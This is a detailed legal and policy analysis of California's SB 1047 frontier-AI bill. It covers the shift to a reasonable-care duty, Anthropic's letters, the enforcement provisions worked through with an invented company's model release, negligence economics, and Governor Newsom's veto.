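Subdivision (c) still provided that a developer "shall not" release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, rather than imposing a duty of care. A developer could therefore have taken every reasonable precaution and still been forbidden to release its model.

The drafters put "reasonable care" into five clauses of the section but left it out of the ban. Courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate, so a judge would probably not have accepted careful conduct as a complete defence to a breach of the ban. Supporters tended to omit the ban when they described the bill. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill, said that it "simply requires" reasonable care in testing and reasonable precautions before release.

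The ban applied regardless of care, so the switch from assurance to care made little difference for a clearly dangerous model, which neither text allowed a developer to release. The switch could have mattered for the careful developer in the example. Its average estimate of 1 in 34,000 was below the ban's limit of 1 in 10,000, and it could have failed the July standard only because it was too unsure. If its pessimistic estimate had been 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000, the average would have risen to about 1 in 4,800, and the ban would have applied.

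The ban therefore still limited the risk itself, but it did not replace the earlier requirement to have good evidence that the risk was below the limit. It also did not apply to training. The July protocol had to give assurance that the developer would not *produce* a model with an unreasonable risk. After August, only the duty to take reasonable care covered that stage.

The amendments narrowed the ban in some ways and broadened it in others. "Will cause" is narrower than "can cause" because a well-guarded model may be able to do something that it is very unlikely to do in practice. "Materially enable" excludes trivial help. The July ban covered only commercial and public use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that this text did not mention private or non-profit use, which left it unclear how the ban affected companies using models in-house. The enrolled text resolved this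 by forbidding any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could have run a risky model solely on its own premises, for instance to write its own software, under the July ban but not under the final one.

### Anthropic's two letters

Many of the August amendments followed a 23 July letter from Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if the Legislature made all of the company's proposed changes.

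Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could sue a company for large penalties, before any harm, if its tests did not provide "reasonable assurance" or its plan fell short in some other way. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to enforce such a standard. Its leaders had spent months on its own safety policy, which was less than a year old, and still found it ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product launch. A regulator writing rules at that stage might require things that did not work.

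Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what was in it. Before any harm, the state would act mainly against companies that failed to publish a plan, did not follow their plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

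To defend this last part, the letter compared AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, its maker is rightly not liable, because it could not realistically have prevented that use. Developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that they "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them. One might not expect a company asking for a weaker bill to state developers' responsibility so strongly.

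In the letter, Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care." The letter did not propose replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the developer's ongoing duties. The Legislature accepted the factor, but it also required developers to exercise reasonable care starting before training.

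| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Leave the content of safety plans to companies | Refused: plans still had to meet the care duty and cover listed topics |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging care | Granted |
| Confine pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: narrower penalties, but injunctions for any violation |
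| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Stop requiring fully specified tests before training | Granted |
| Publish redacted safety plans | Granted |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Granted |
| Remove identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Refused |
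| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Refused |

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company now considered the bill "halfway" between its own proposal and the earlier text. Anthropic believed that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The letter stopped short of the support Anthropic had offered in return for all the changes it had requested.

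Amodei counted the clearer standard of care among the bill's main benefits. The bill would confirm that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and would tie their liability to the quality of their safety plans. He also said it would make companies be honest about those plans. In the same letter, he discussed what any law on frontier models should contain, and warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability, regulation of insurance, or private regulators rewarded for preventing catastrophes.

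Amodei's remaining worries were about how the reasonable care standard would be enforced before any harm occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole section every year, including its language about reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before anyone was hurt. Amodei thought these provisions would probably be manageable, but their ambiguity concerned him.

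The worry about audits is a good one, because courts have developed the idea of reasonable care mostly by looking back at accidents, where they can consider a particular injury and a particular omission. An auditor would have had neither, and would have had to judge whether a company was being careful enough about events that had never happened. Agreed technical standards would have made this easier, but the lack of them was Anthropic's reason for opposing stricter rules.

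### The sponsors' reason for the change

Calvin explained the change by pointing out that models can surprise their developers and nobody could foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort liability.

The July text had never required developers to foresee everything, so replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" conceded more than necessary to critics who said it did. According to Brookings, the misreading of "reasonable assurance" as a demand for proof probably helped to get the phrase removed.

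A better version of the sponsors' reason is that a claim that a model's *total* risk is acceptably low has to include dangers nobody has thought of, and a developer can't test for those. Negligence law avoids this problem by holding people responsible only for risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. But if that is why the standard changed, the change had a drawback, because the developer no longer had to account for unknown dangers when it judged whether its plan was good enough. AI is known for surprising its makers, so those dangers might be a large part of the risk.

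### A lower standard, settled law or an existing duty

Close observers of the bill described the change in three ways: as a lower safety standard, as a move to better-established law, and as a restatement of a duty developers already had. These descriptions are compatible, and Brookings offers all three in one article.

Brookings expected "likely less rigor" on safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard", although he supported the bill and thought a better light-touch version was unlikely ever to pass. They were right that the new standard was weaker, but how much weaker would have depended on the developer. The difference would have been small for a company with strong evidence that its model was safe, and larger for one that had done its best and still did not know whether its model was safe. Brookings considered the new limits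 on suing before harm occurred more important than the change of wording.

The amendment added some legal certainty, though the gain is easy to overstate. Reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it, as Brookings says, and California already had a standard jury instruction for it. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have had to draft new model instructions and submit them to the Judicial Council. But precedent mainly guides how a court approaches the issue. No earlier case had decided how many weeks of testing a careful developer would do before releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon. A company's lawyers would therefore have recognized the standard but been unable to tell the engineers when to stop testing.

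The claim that the bill restated existing law had the most support. Brookings wrote that AI developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill largely clarified what that meant for frontier models. In July, Anthropic had described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". In April, when the bill still had its original test, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had listed the general negligence statute as existing law. The enrolled bill made its duties cumulative with those under other laws, so it would not have replaced an ordinary negligence claim.

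thezvi tested the claim by imagining a catastrophe with and without the bill. Without it, a careless developer whose model caused the disaster would be sued and would probably "lose big", perhaps with punitive damages. With it, much the same would happen, except that the court would also have the safety plan and risk assessment as evidence, and the Attorney General would clearly be able to sue. He concluded that the bill's main addition was transparency.

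The most disputable assumption in this comparison is that the developer owes a duty of care under current law. The developer could argue that negligence law limits liability for misuse by strangers and for purely financial loss, or ask a judge for an exemption like the one Gilead won in 2026. The bill would have left much less room for these arguments because it named the harms and expressly covered a developer that "materially enabled" someone else to cause them.

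A careless developer could also have broken the law without hurting anyone, because the bill required developers to take care not to create an unreasonable *risk*. "Restated" therefore fairly describes the standard of conduct, but not the harms it covered, who could enforce it or when. Supporters had a political reason to stress the similarity, since a bill that repeats a rule from 1872 is hard to call extreme.

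### Opponents who were not persuaded

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce continued to oppose the bill. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), addressed to legislators before the final votes, the Chamber conceded that the amendments dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but said they left most of the bill's core problems in place. It also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable under the new standard if the developer could not "totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm" through a third party's later acts.

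It could, because reasonable care has never required anyone to eliminate a risk. Car makers know that drunk drivers will kill people with their cars, but that doesn't make selling cars negligent. But the Chamber had a point if jurors judged the release with hindsight, after mass casualties.

The Chamber also compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous vehicle around their engine, and who are "automatically liable" if someone does. Such a rule would be stricter than strict product liability, which requires a defect. The amendments had moved the bill further from such a rule by excluding harms that the developer's own model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable.

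In the Chamber's harder example, a third party fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. If the original model made the job much easier, the exclusion would not have applied. The developer would then have had to show that it took reasonable care against this kind of modification, and would still have been subject to the ban.

Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, objected on different grounds. They wrote to the Assembly Speaker on 19 August, praising the "great improvements" in the amended bill, especially public reporting, but asking the Assembly to reject it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were too undeveloped to support such a law. They also thought that Congress should handle the subject, and that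 controlling the physical materials and tools for making weapons would do more good than controlling models.

The immaturity of the science was a stronger argument against reasonable assurance than against reasonable care. Without good tests, a developer can't be confident in the result, but it can still use the available tests as a careful company would. Lofgren and Eshoo did not say why that would be too much to ask. Their argument works better as a warning about enforcement, because without accepted tests a court would have little to measure a developer's conduct against.

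They also feared that the bill would push developers to stop publishing their most capable models for anyone to download. Changing the standard did not remove that pressure. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities without restrictions, because people could cheaply remove its safeguards. But it added that this mattered only to the extent that existing tort law did not already expose the developer to the same finding.

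## How the care duty would have been enforced: one model release worked through

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued a developer that neglected its duty of care. Section 22606 listed the remedies he could seek, and the August 2024 amendments rewrote that list. The amended text did not limit him to suing after a disaster, though some summaries concluded that it did.

### What the amendments removed

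Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, published anonymized incident reports and charged fees to fund its work. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) strikes out the division and gives three of its jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. A nine-member board would have approved the agency's rules.

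No one took over the job of advising the Attorney General. He would have received the safety plans, compliance statements and incident reports directly and had to find his own experts to interpret them.

The perjury penalty disappeared too, but a senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. Calvin said the new statements fell under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Each statement still had to include an assessment of the risk that following the safety plan might not prevent a critical harm, so it could have been used as evidence against a developer that had released a model despite doubts.

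The most important change concerned a condition about harm, which the amendments moved from one remedy to another.

| | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties on developers, based on compute cost | For any violation from 2026 | Only for a violation from 2026 that causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or is "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" |
| Injunctions | Only if the model had caused such harm or posed such a threat | No such condition |
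| Orders to shut down or delete a model | Expressly available | Not mentioned |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Available | Available |
| Who could sue | Attorney General, and the Labor Commissioner on some whistleblower claims | Attorney General |

The condition also became harder to meet when it moved. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's violation caused the harm, whereas the July version required only that the model caused it.

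An advocacy group complained in Tech Policy Press that lobbying had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms and that its requirements had become suggestions. The second claim is wrong, because section 22603 still used "shall" to set out developers' duties. The group had a better case on penalties, because developers would no longer have faced them for carelessness that neither caused nor threatened harm.

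### Whether the Attorney General had to wait for harm

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said the Attorney General could now "only sue for injunctive relief after an event". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) described a milder limit, under which he could not sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe but could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

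The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter" and then listed the remedies. The harm condition is part of the first item, on penalties. The fourth item consists of four words, "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no condition. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires.)

A developer might have argued that the condition applied to the whole list, but the bill's history would have made this difficult. The July text restricted injunctions to cases of harm or imminent threat, and the Legislature deleted that sentence. Consumer Watchdog therefore had the change to injunctions backwards, since the Attorney General needed harm or a threat only before August. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) more accurately described the result as damages and injunctions, with civil penalties "in limited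 circumstances".

An injunction might still have been hard to get, though probably easier for this plaintiff than Calvin suggested. He wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable". But the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) helps government bodies that seek an injunction under a statute that specifically authorizes one. If the government shows that it will probably win the case, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the two harms.

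Even penalties did not always require an injury, because an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" was enough. Lawyers would have disputed whether "imminent" applied to "threat" as well as "risk." If it applied only to "risk," any threat to public safety would have been enough, and the Attorney General could have argued that every model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties was such a threat. Courts would probably have applied "imminent" to both words, since otherwise the condition would have excluded very little.

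Any bodily harm, property damage or theft would have satisfied the injury condition, even if it fell short of a catastrophe. A developer with poor security might therefore have owed a penalty if hackers stole its own model.

Two smaller penalties did not depend on harm. One, borrowed from the Labor Code, enforced whistleblower protections. The other, $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, applied to auditors and to companies that run large computing clusters. Fortune mistakenly reported those amounts as the penalties for AI developers, who could have faced penalties hundreds of times larger.

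### An invented release

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and Northgate, an invented company, had trained a model with $200 million of computing power. In its published safety and security protocol, Northgate had promised eight weeks of testing by outside biologists before any release. In April 2026, five weeks into the tests, a rival announced a similar model.

The biologists had already found that the model would explain how to grow dangerous viruses if a user split the question into harmless-looking parts. Northgate's head of safety wanted to finish the tests and build a stronger filter, which would have delayed the release by two months and cost $30 million, mostly in lost sales. She estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would help someone cause mass deaths. The product team estimated 1 in 1 million, arguing that growing a virus takes laboratory skills that no chatbot can teach.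 The chief executive had engineers block the particular questions the biologists had used, and released the model.

To decide whether Northgate had taken reasonable care, a court would have started with four considerations in section 22606(b), which the bill called "relevant but not conclusive".

**The quality of the protocol.** Northgate's protocol named its tests and involved outsiders, which would have counted in its favour. But it let the chief executive approve a release if the remaining risk was "acceptable", without defining the word, so a third party could not have checked compliance. Section 22603 required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail to allow that check.

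Northgate's protocol promised eight weeks of tests, but the company did only five. This would have counted against it in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. It would also have violated a separate duty to implement the protocol as written, which reasonable care did not qualify. The skipped weeks would have been the Attorney General's easiest claim, since the test dates would have proved it.

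Before the release, Northgate could have avoided the problem by changing its protocol to require only five weeks. The bill allowed changes under a procedure described in the protocol, and gave developers 30 days to publish them. The shorter period would have looked worse under the first factor, but the public might not have seen the change until the model was in use.

The court would have had to consider whether Northgate's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models, both on paper and in practice. If one rival had tested for twelve weeks and two others for four, Northgate's five weeks would have looked ordinary. The comparison would have involved very few companies, and a developer well ahead of the others would have had no comparable rival. The Attorney General could have demanded every developer's full protocol, while Northgate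 would have seen only its rivals' redacted copies unless the court ordered further disclosure.

**How well the developer investigated and managed the risk.** Northgate paid for serious tests, found a real weakness and recorded an argument about it, all of which is evidence of rigour. But the head of safety's memo would also have proved that the company knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. A company that never looked for weaknesses would have had no such memo, but it would have done badly on this factor.

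The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) includes a draft of the bill with an earlier list of considerations, meant for model jury instructions. Under that list, a jury would have considered how well the developer measured risk, compared with what was reasonably possible "given the state-of-the-art", and whether following the protocol might plausibly have prevented the particular harm. The final list omitted both points. Northgate could have used the first to argue that nobody in 2026 knew how to measure such a risk. The second would have made little sense in a case brought before any harm occurred.

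The final four factors also leave out the cost of a precaution and the size of the danger. Three are about the protocol or how the developer carried it out, and the fourth is about how the developer investigated and managed risk. They help identify a company that didn't try, but they don't determine whether Northgate should have spent the $30 million.

### The audit, the injunction and the penalty

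From January 2026, two years earlier than in the July text, Northgate would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to report on its compliance and internal controls. Northgate would have published a redacted copy of the report. The agency's binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors might have had to work without them.

The audit could have taken place months after the release. Any competent auditor would have noticed the three missing weeks of tests. Whether Northgate had taken reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" would have been much harder to judge, and an auditor paid by Northgate had reason to be lenient. The bill gave the company no protection in court for a favourable report, but an unfavourable one would have given the Attorney General most of what he needed to sue before anyone was hurt.

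The bill's penalty for auditors appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires developers to publish the report, but the ban on knowing misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph (7). The error probably would not have mattered, because the penalty also applied to auditors who intentionally violated the other paragraphs.

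If the head of safety had gone to the Attorney General in April, the bill would have prohibited Northgate from retaliating against her. The Attorney General could have asked for an order keeping the model off the market until Northgate finished its tests. The broken promise of eight weeks would have made the case fairly simple, and Northgate would have had to persuade the judge that a delay would do it grave harm. Without a whistleblower, the Attorney General might have heard nothing until the compliance statement arrived, up to 30 days after release. An injunction could still have made Northgate switch off a model on its own servers by then, but could not have recalled one it had published for anyone to download.

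He could not have collected a penalty from Northgate at that stage unless he showed an imminent threat. Now suppose that two amateurs follow the model's instructions and fall ill. Their injuries are nowhere near a critical harm, but they are bodily harm. The most Northgate could owe for a first violation is 10 percent of its compute cost:

0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

For any later violation, the cap is 30 percent:

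0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

The bill did not specify whether two breaches in the same release, such as the skipped tests and the weak filter, counted as a first and a later violation. If they did, Northgate's maximum penalty would have been $80 million.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March text as basing the penalty more broadly, on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour. Even the narrower version was far above SB 53's later cap of $1 million per violation, but it was less than the $30 million that Northgate saved by releasing early. If the company had considered only a first penalty, it would have released the model even if it was certain to pay. Any stronger financial deterrent would have had to come from damages, which depended on what a court thought the care duty required.

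### The Learned Hand formula

Learned Hand's formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a company must take a precaution if the burden of doing so is less than the probability of the harm times the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand put no figures into the formula. He decided it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

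Northgate's precaution cost $30 million. Assume for now that it would have removed the risk completely. If the loss is $500 million, the bill's damage threshold, the company was negligent only if

*P* > $30 million / $500 million = 6%

Nobody at Northgate thought the risk was anywhere near that high. But they were worried about deaths, and US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate, 10,000 deaths are a loss of $130 billion and a million deaths a loss of $13 trillion. The table gives *P* × *L* for each loss, with the cases where Northgate should have spent the $30 million in bold.

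| Loss | *P* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 deaths | **$1.3 billion** | **$130 million** | $1.3 million | $130,000 |
| 1 million deaths | **$130 billion** | **$13 billion** | **$130 million** | $13 million |

For 10,000 deaths, the break-even probability is about 1 in 4,300. The company is clearly negligent if the head of safety's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, and clearly not negligent if the product team's estimate of 1 in 1 million is right.

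No experiment could have settled this. If *n* releases of a certain kind have caused no disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident that the chance of one per release is below about 3/*n*. Thirty uneventful releases would only rule out a chance above about 10%. Ruling out the head of safety's figure would take about 3,000 uneventful releases of models as dangerous as Northgate's.

A second unknown is how much the precaution would have helped. Strictly, *P* is how much the precaution *reduces* the probability. If the extra tests and the filter would have stopped only half of the possible attacks, every figure in the table halves. Northgate could not have known that proportion before it finished the tests.

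The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. If a $100,000 fix would have prevented the 10,000 deaths, Northgate should have made it at any probability above 1 in 1.3 million. Even the product team's estimate is higher than that. A court could therefore have faulted a company for skipping a cheap, obvious precaution without deciding whose estimate was right. It would have needed to settle the probability only for expensive choices, such as whether to delay a release.

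### What a California jury would have heard

California's standard jury instruction, in the law firm Nakase Wade's copy, contains only the test of the reasonably careful person, not the formula. The Judicial Council of California (2026) revised several negligence instructions this July, but not this one.

Jurors get something closer to Hand's formula in cases about dangerous property. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), they may consider how likely harm was (*P*), how serious it would probably be (*L*) and how difficult it was to protect against (*B*), but nobody asks them to multiply these factors.

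Under SB 1047, a judge would presumably have added the four statutory factors to the usual jury instruction. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to propose special instructions for these cases, but after August no one had that job. A jury might not have heard the Attorney General's case at all. Judges decide on injunctions without a jury, and in 2020 the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its unfair competition law. The court might have treated SB 1047 the same way. Victims suing for ordinary negligence would have had a right to a jury.

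Showing jurors its own version of the table could have backfired on Northgate. The economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about car makers that had left out a safety feature, and found that jurors tended to punish a company more if it had first compared the feature's cost with the value of the lives at stake. They also set higher awards against companies that had used a *higher* value for each life, apparently because the larger number stuck in their minds. If real jurors react the same way, a developer that carefully works out whether it owes a precaution creates evidence that it put a price on people's lives, and jurors could punish it more for that.

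### Negligence as a protection against catastrophe

Scholars who write about AI and tort law mostly agree that negligence liability would give developers some reason to be careful, but they disagree about whether it would be enough when the possible harm is catastrophic.

One weakness of using industry custom as a yardstick is that "comparable" protocols may all be poor if the leading developers are racing each other. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged". SB 1047 left room for the same ruling because the comparison with rivals wouldn't have settled whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

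The judges in *The T.J. Hooper* could point to the radio, a cheap device that plainly worked, but many of the dangers of frontier models have no comparable safeguard. Custom is more useful when one developer is ahead of the others on safety. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND that developers who don't use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. On that view, the rival's twelve weeks of testing would have made Northgate's five harder to defend.

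Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, negligence must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. If someone released a virus after using Northgate's model, the plaintiffs would have to show that the model gave the attacker real help and that the missing tests or the better filter would have made a difference. The attacker may also have used other companies' models and a textbook. That would not automatically excuse Northgate, because several causes can each be a substantial factor, but if the attacker had died, the plaintiffs might not have the evidence they needed.

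SB 1047 would have made some of this easier. Developers would have had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to ensure that harm could be traced to their models. An investigator could have rerun Northgate's tests for the missing three weeks to see what they would have found. The Attorney General would not have needed to prove that anyone had been hurt to get an injunction.

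The size of the losses is a more serious problem. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 1984 that liability works poorly when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose Northgate's assets are worth $5 billion. It can't lose more than that, even if its model causes $130 billion of harm. To the company, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster is therefore worth

$5 billion / 1,000 = $5 million

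So even if Northgate's directors believed their head of safety and were sure that a court would find them negligent, they would still have been better off financially skipping the $30 million precaution. They might have taken the precaution anyway out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but not because of the threat of damages.

To stop companies from hiding their assets, Section 22606 required courts to disregard the corporate structure if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. It also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. Both rules would have helped victims reach money that existed, but a $5 billion company still could not have paid $130 billion, and the bill did not require developers to buy insurance.

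Shavell's framework also contains the best argument for liability. A regulator who sets safety rules has to know which precautions work, whereas a court awarding damages can leave that to the company, which usually knows much more about its own product. If Northgate had expected to pay for the harm, it would have had a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Its engineers might have found a $2 million filter that worked better than three more weeks of tests, without any official needing to know that such a filter was possible. This is a considerable advantage in a field where experts disagree about what works.

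Negligence loses part of that advantage because a court has to identify something the developer should have done differently, as law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer might take every precaution a court could name and still build a system that is too dangerous. Weil would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development, so that the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The court would then not need to know the right precautions either.

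Strict liability alone does nothing about losses that nobody can pay, so Weil also proposed requiring insurance and charging developers for catastrophic risk when something smaller goes wrong. Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of $130 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. If the accident happens, the court would add punitive damages of

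$130 million / 0.1 = $1.3 billion

The developer would then face the full expected cost of the catastrophe in advance, while it could still pay. California would have to change its law to allow this, because its courts award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and SB 1047 kept that rule. The court would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which Northgate's two teams could not agree on.

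## The veto and the expert report that recommended transparency

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Two other sources published different counts. Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15.

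A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, and members can often add their votes later the same day if that doesn't change the outcome. Fortune probably reported the tally from just after the bill reached 41. Wiener's figures and the Journal's both add up to 64 votes, so either one member switched from yes to no or somebody miscounted. The Journal lists no vote change for this bill.

Seven Democrats joined nine Republicans in voting no, and two Republicans voted yes. Another 13 members answered that morning's roll call but did not vote on the bill. Because a bill needs 41 votes to pass regardless of how many members vote, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

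In May, the Senate voted on a text that still contained the limited duty exemption and had no general care duty. That vote, 32 to 1 according to LegiScan's *Votes*, looks much more decisive, but senators did not accept the final text until 29 August.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, and it did not override this veto. CalMatters still lists "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" as the bill's last action.

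### Newsom's objections

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He objected to the evidence behind the bill and to its criteria for what to regulate.

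The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This gap was real, because a model trained only on genetic sequences can use far fewer than 10^26 operations and still help someone design a virus. A state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models.

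But a gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law. President Biden's executive order had addressed this gap with a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Newsom could have asked for something similar. Instead, a year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold and has no lower one for specialized models. Either he had changed his mind about size as a measure of danger, or this objection had mattered less to him than he implied in his veto message.

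Newsom also thought that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". That would be a serious problem if people relied on the law and dropped other precautions. He did not identify any precautions they might drop, and neither California nor Congress had passed a safety law for frontier models that SB 1047 would have displaced. The same objection applies to SB 53.

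Newsom next objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Basing rules on how a model is used makes sense for many harms. A model that sorts job applications needs checks for discrimination that the same model doesn't need when it suggests recipes. This approach works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because a person who wants help with a weapon can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that others use for homework. The danger comes from what the model can do and who can reach it, and the developer knows more about both than the businesses that build on the model.

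The care duty would also have depended partly on context. A developer that gave a few trusted customers access for a narrow task could have justified lighter safeguards than one that released the same model to everyone. Newsom's criticism applies better to the bill's fixed duties, because every covered developer would have needed a written protocol, a shutdown capability and an annual audit.

Newsom's last objection concerned evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means measuring how their capabilities are growing and forecasting from there. Wiener replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis. He had some evidence, including the link between computing power and general performance and the warning signs in tests of existing models. But none of it showed how likely a model above the threshold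 was to help cause mass deaths, and nobody else could show that either.

Newsom contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks". Deepfakes are a known risk because people have already made many of them. A legislature could know the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way only after one had happened, and Newsom himself said California should not wait for that.

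Reasonable care partly avoids this problem because the standard adapts as developers learn more. Newsom ended his argument by asking for similar adaptability, in a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself".

Yet Newsom's message does not mention the care duty or use the words "reasonable care", "negligence" or "liability". He also didn't discuss audits or lawsuits brought before any harm occurred, the two features that still worried Amodei in August. He came closest to discussing the duty with the phrase "stringent standards", but he was objecting to which systems would have to meet them. The message therefore gives no reason to think he found reasonable care too strict or too vague.

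He described the bill only as requiring "certain safeguards and policies". The blogger Zvi responded that this mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Zvi's summary would be a fair description of SB 53, but it makes SB 1047 sound milder than it was because it leaves out the care duty and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

### Pressure on the governor

Opponents campaigned publicly for a veto, so what they wanted is well documented, but it is much harder to establish what persuaded Newsom.

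In a letter on 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers while neglecting demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that Pelosi also urged him not to sign it, to protect innovation. Newsom's veto message has a similar emphasis, praising bills on misinformation, deepfakes and disruption to the workforce, and referring to guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety". The letter may have influenced him, but many opponents were making these points by September, and he could have reached the same view without it.

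OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules. It also warned that SB 1047 could drive businesses out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Industry associations had been arguing for a federal approach since the spring. They said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was already working on guidelines for large models and that state laws would create an inconsistent "patchwork".

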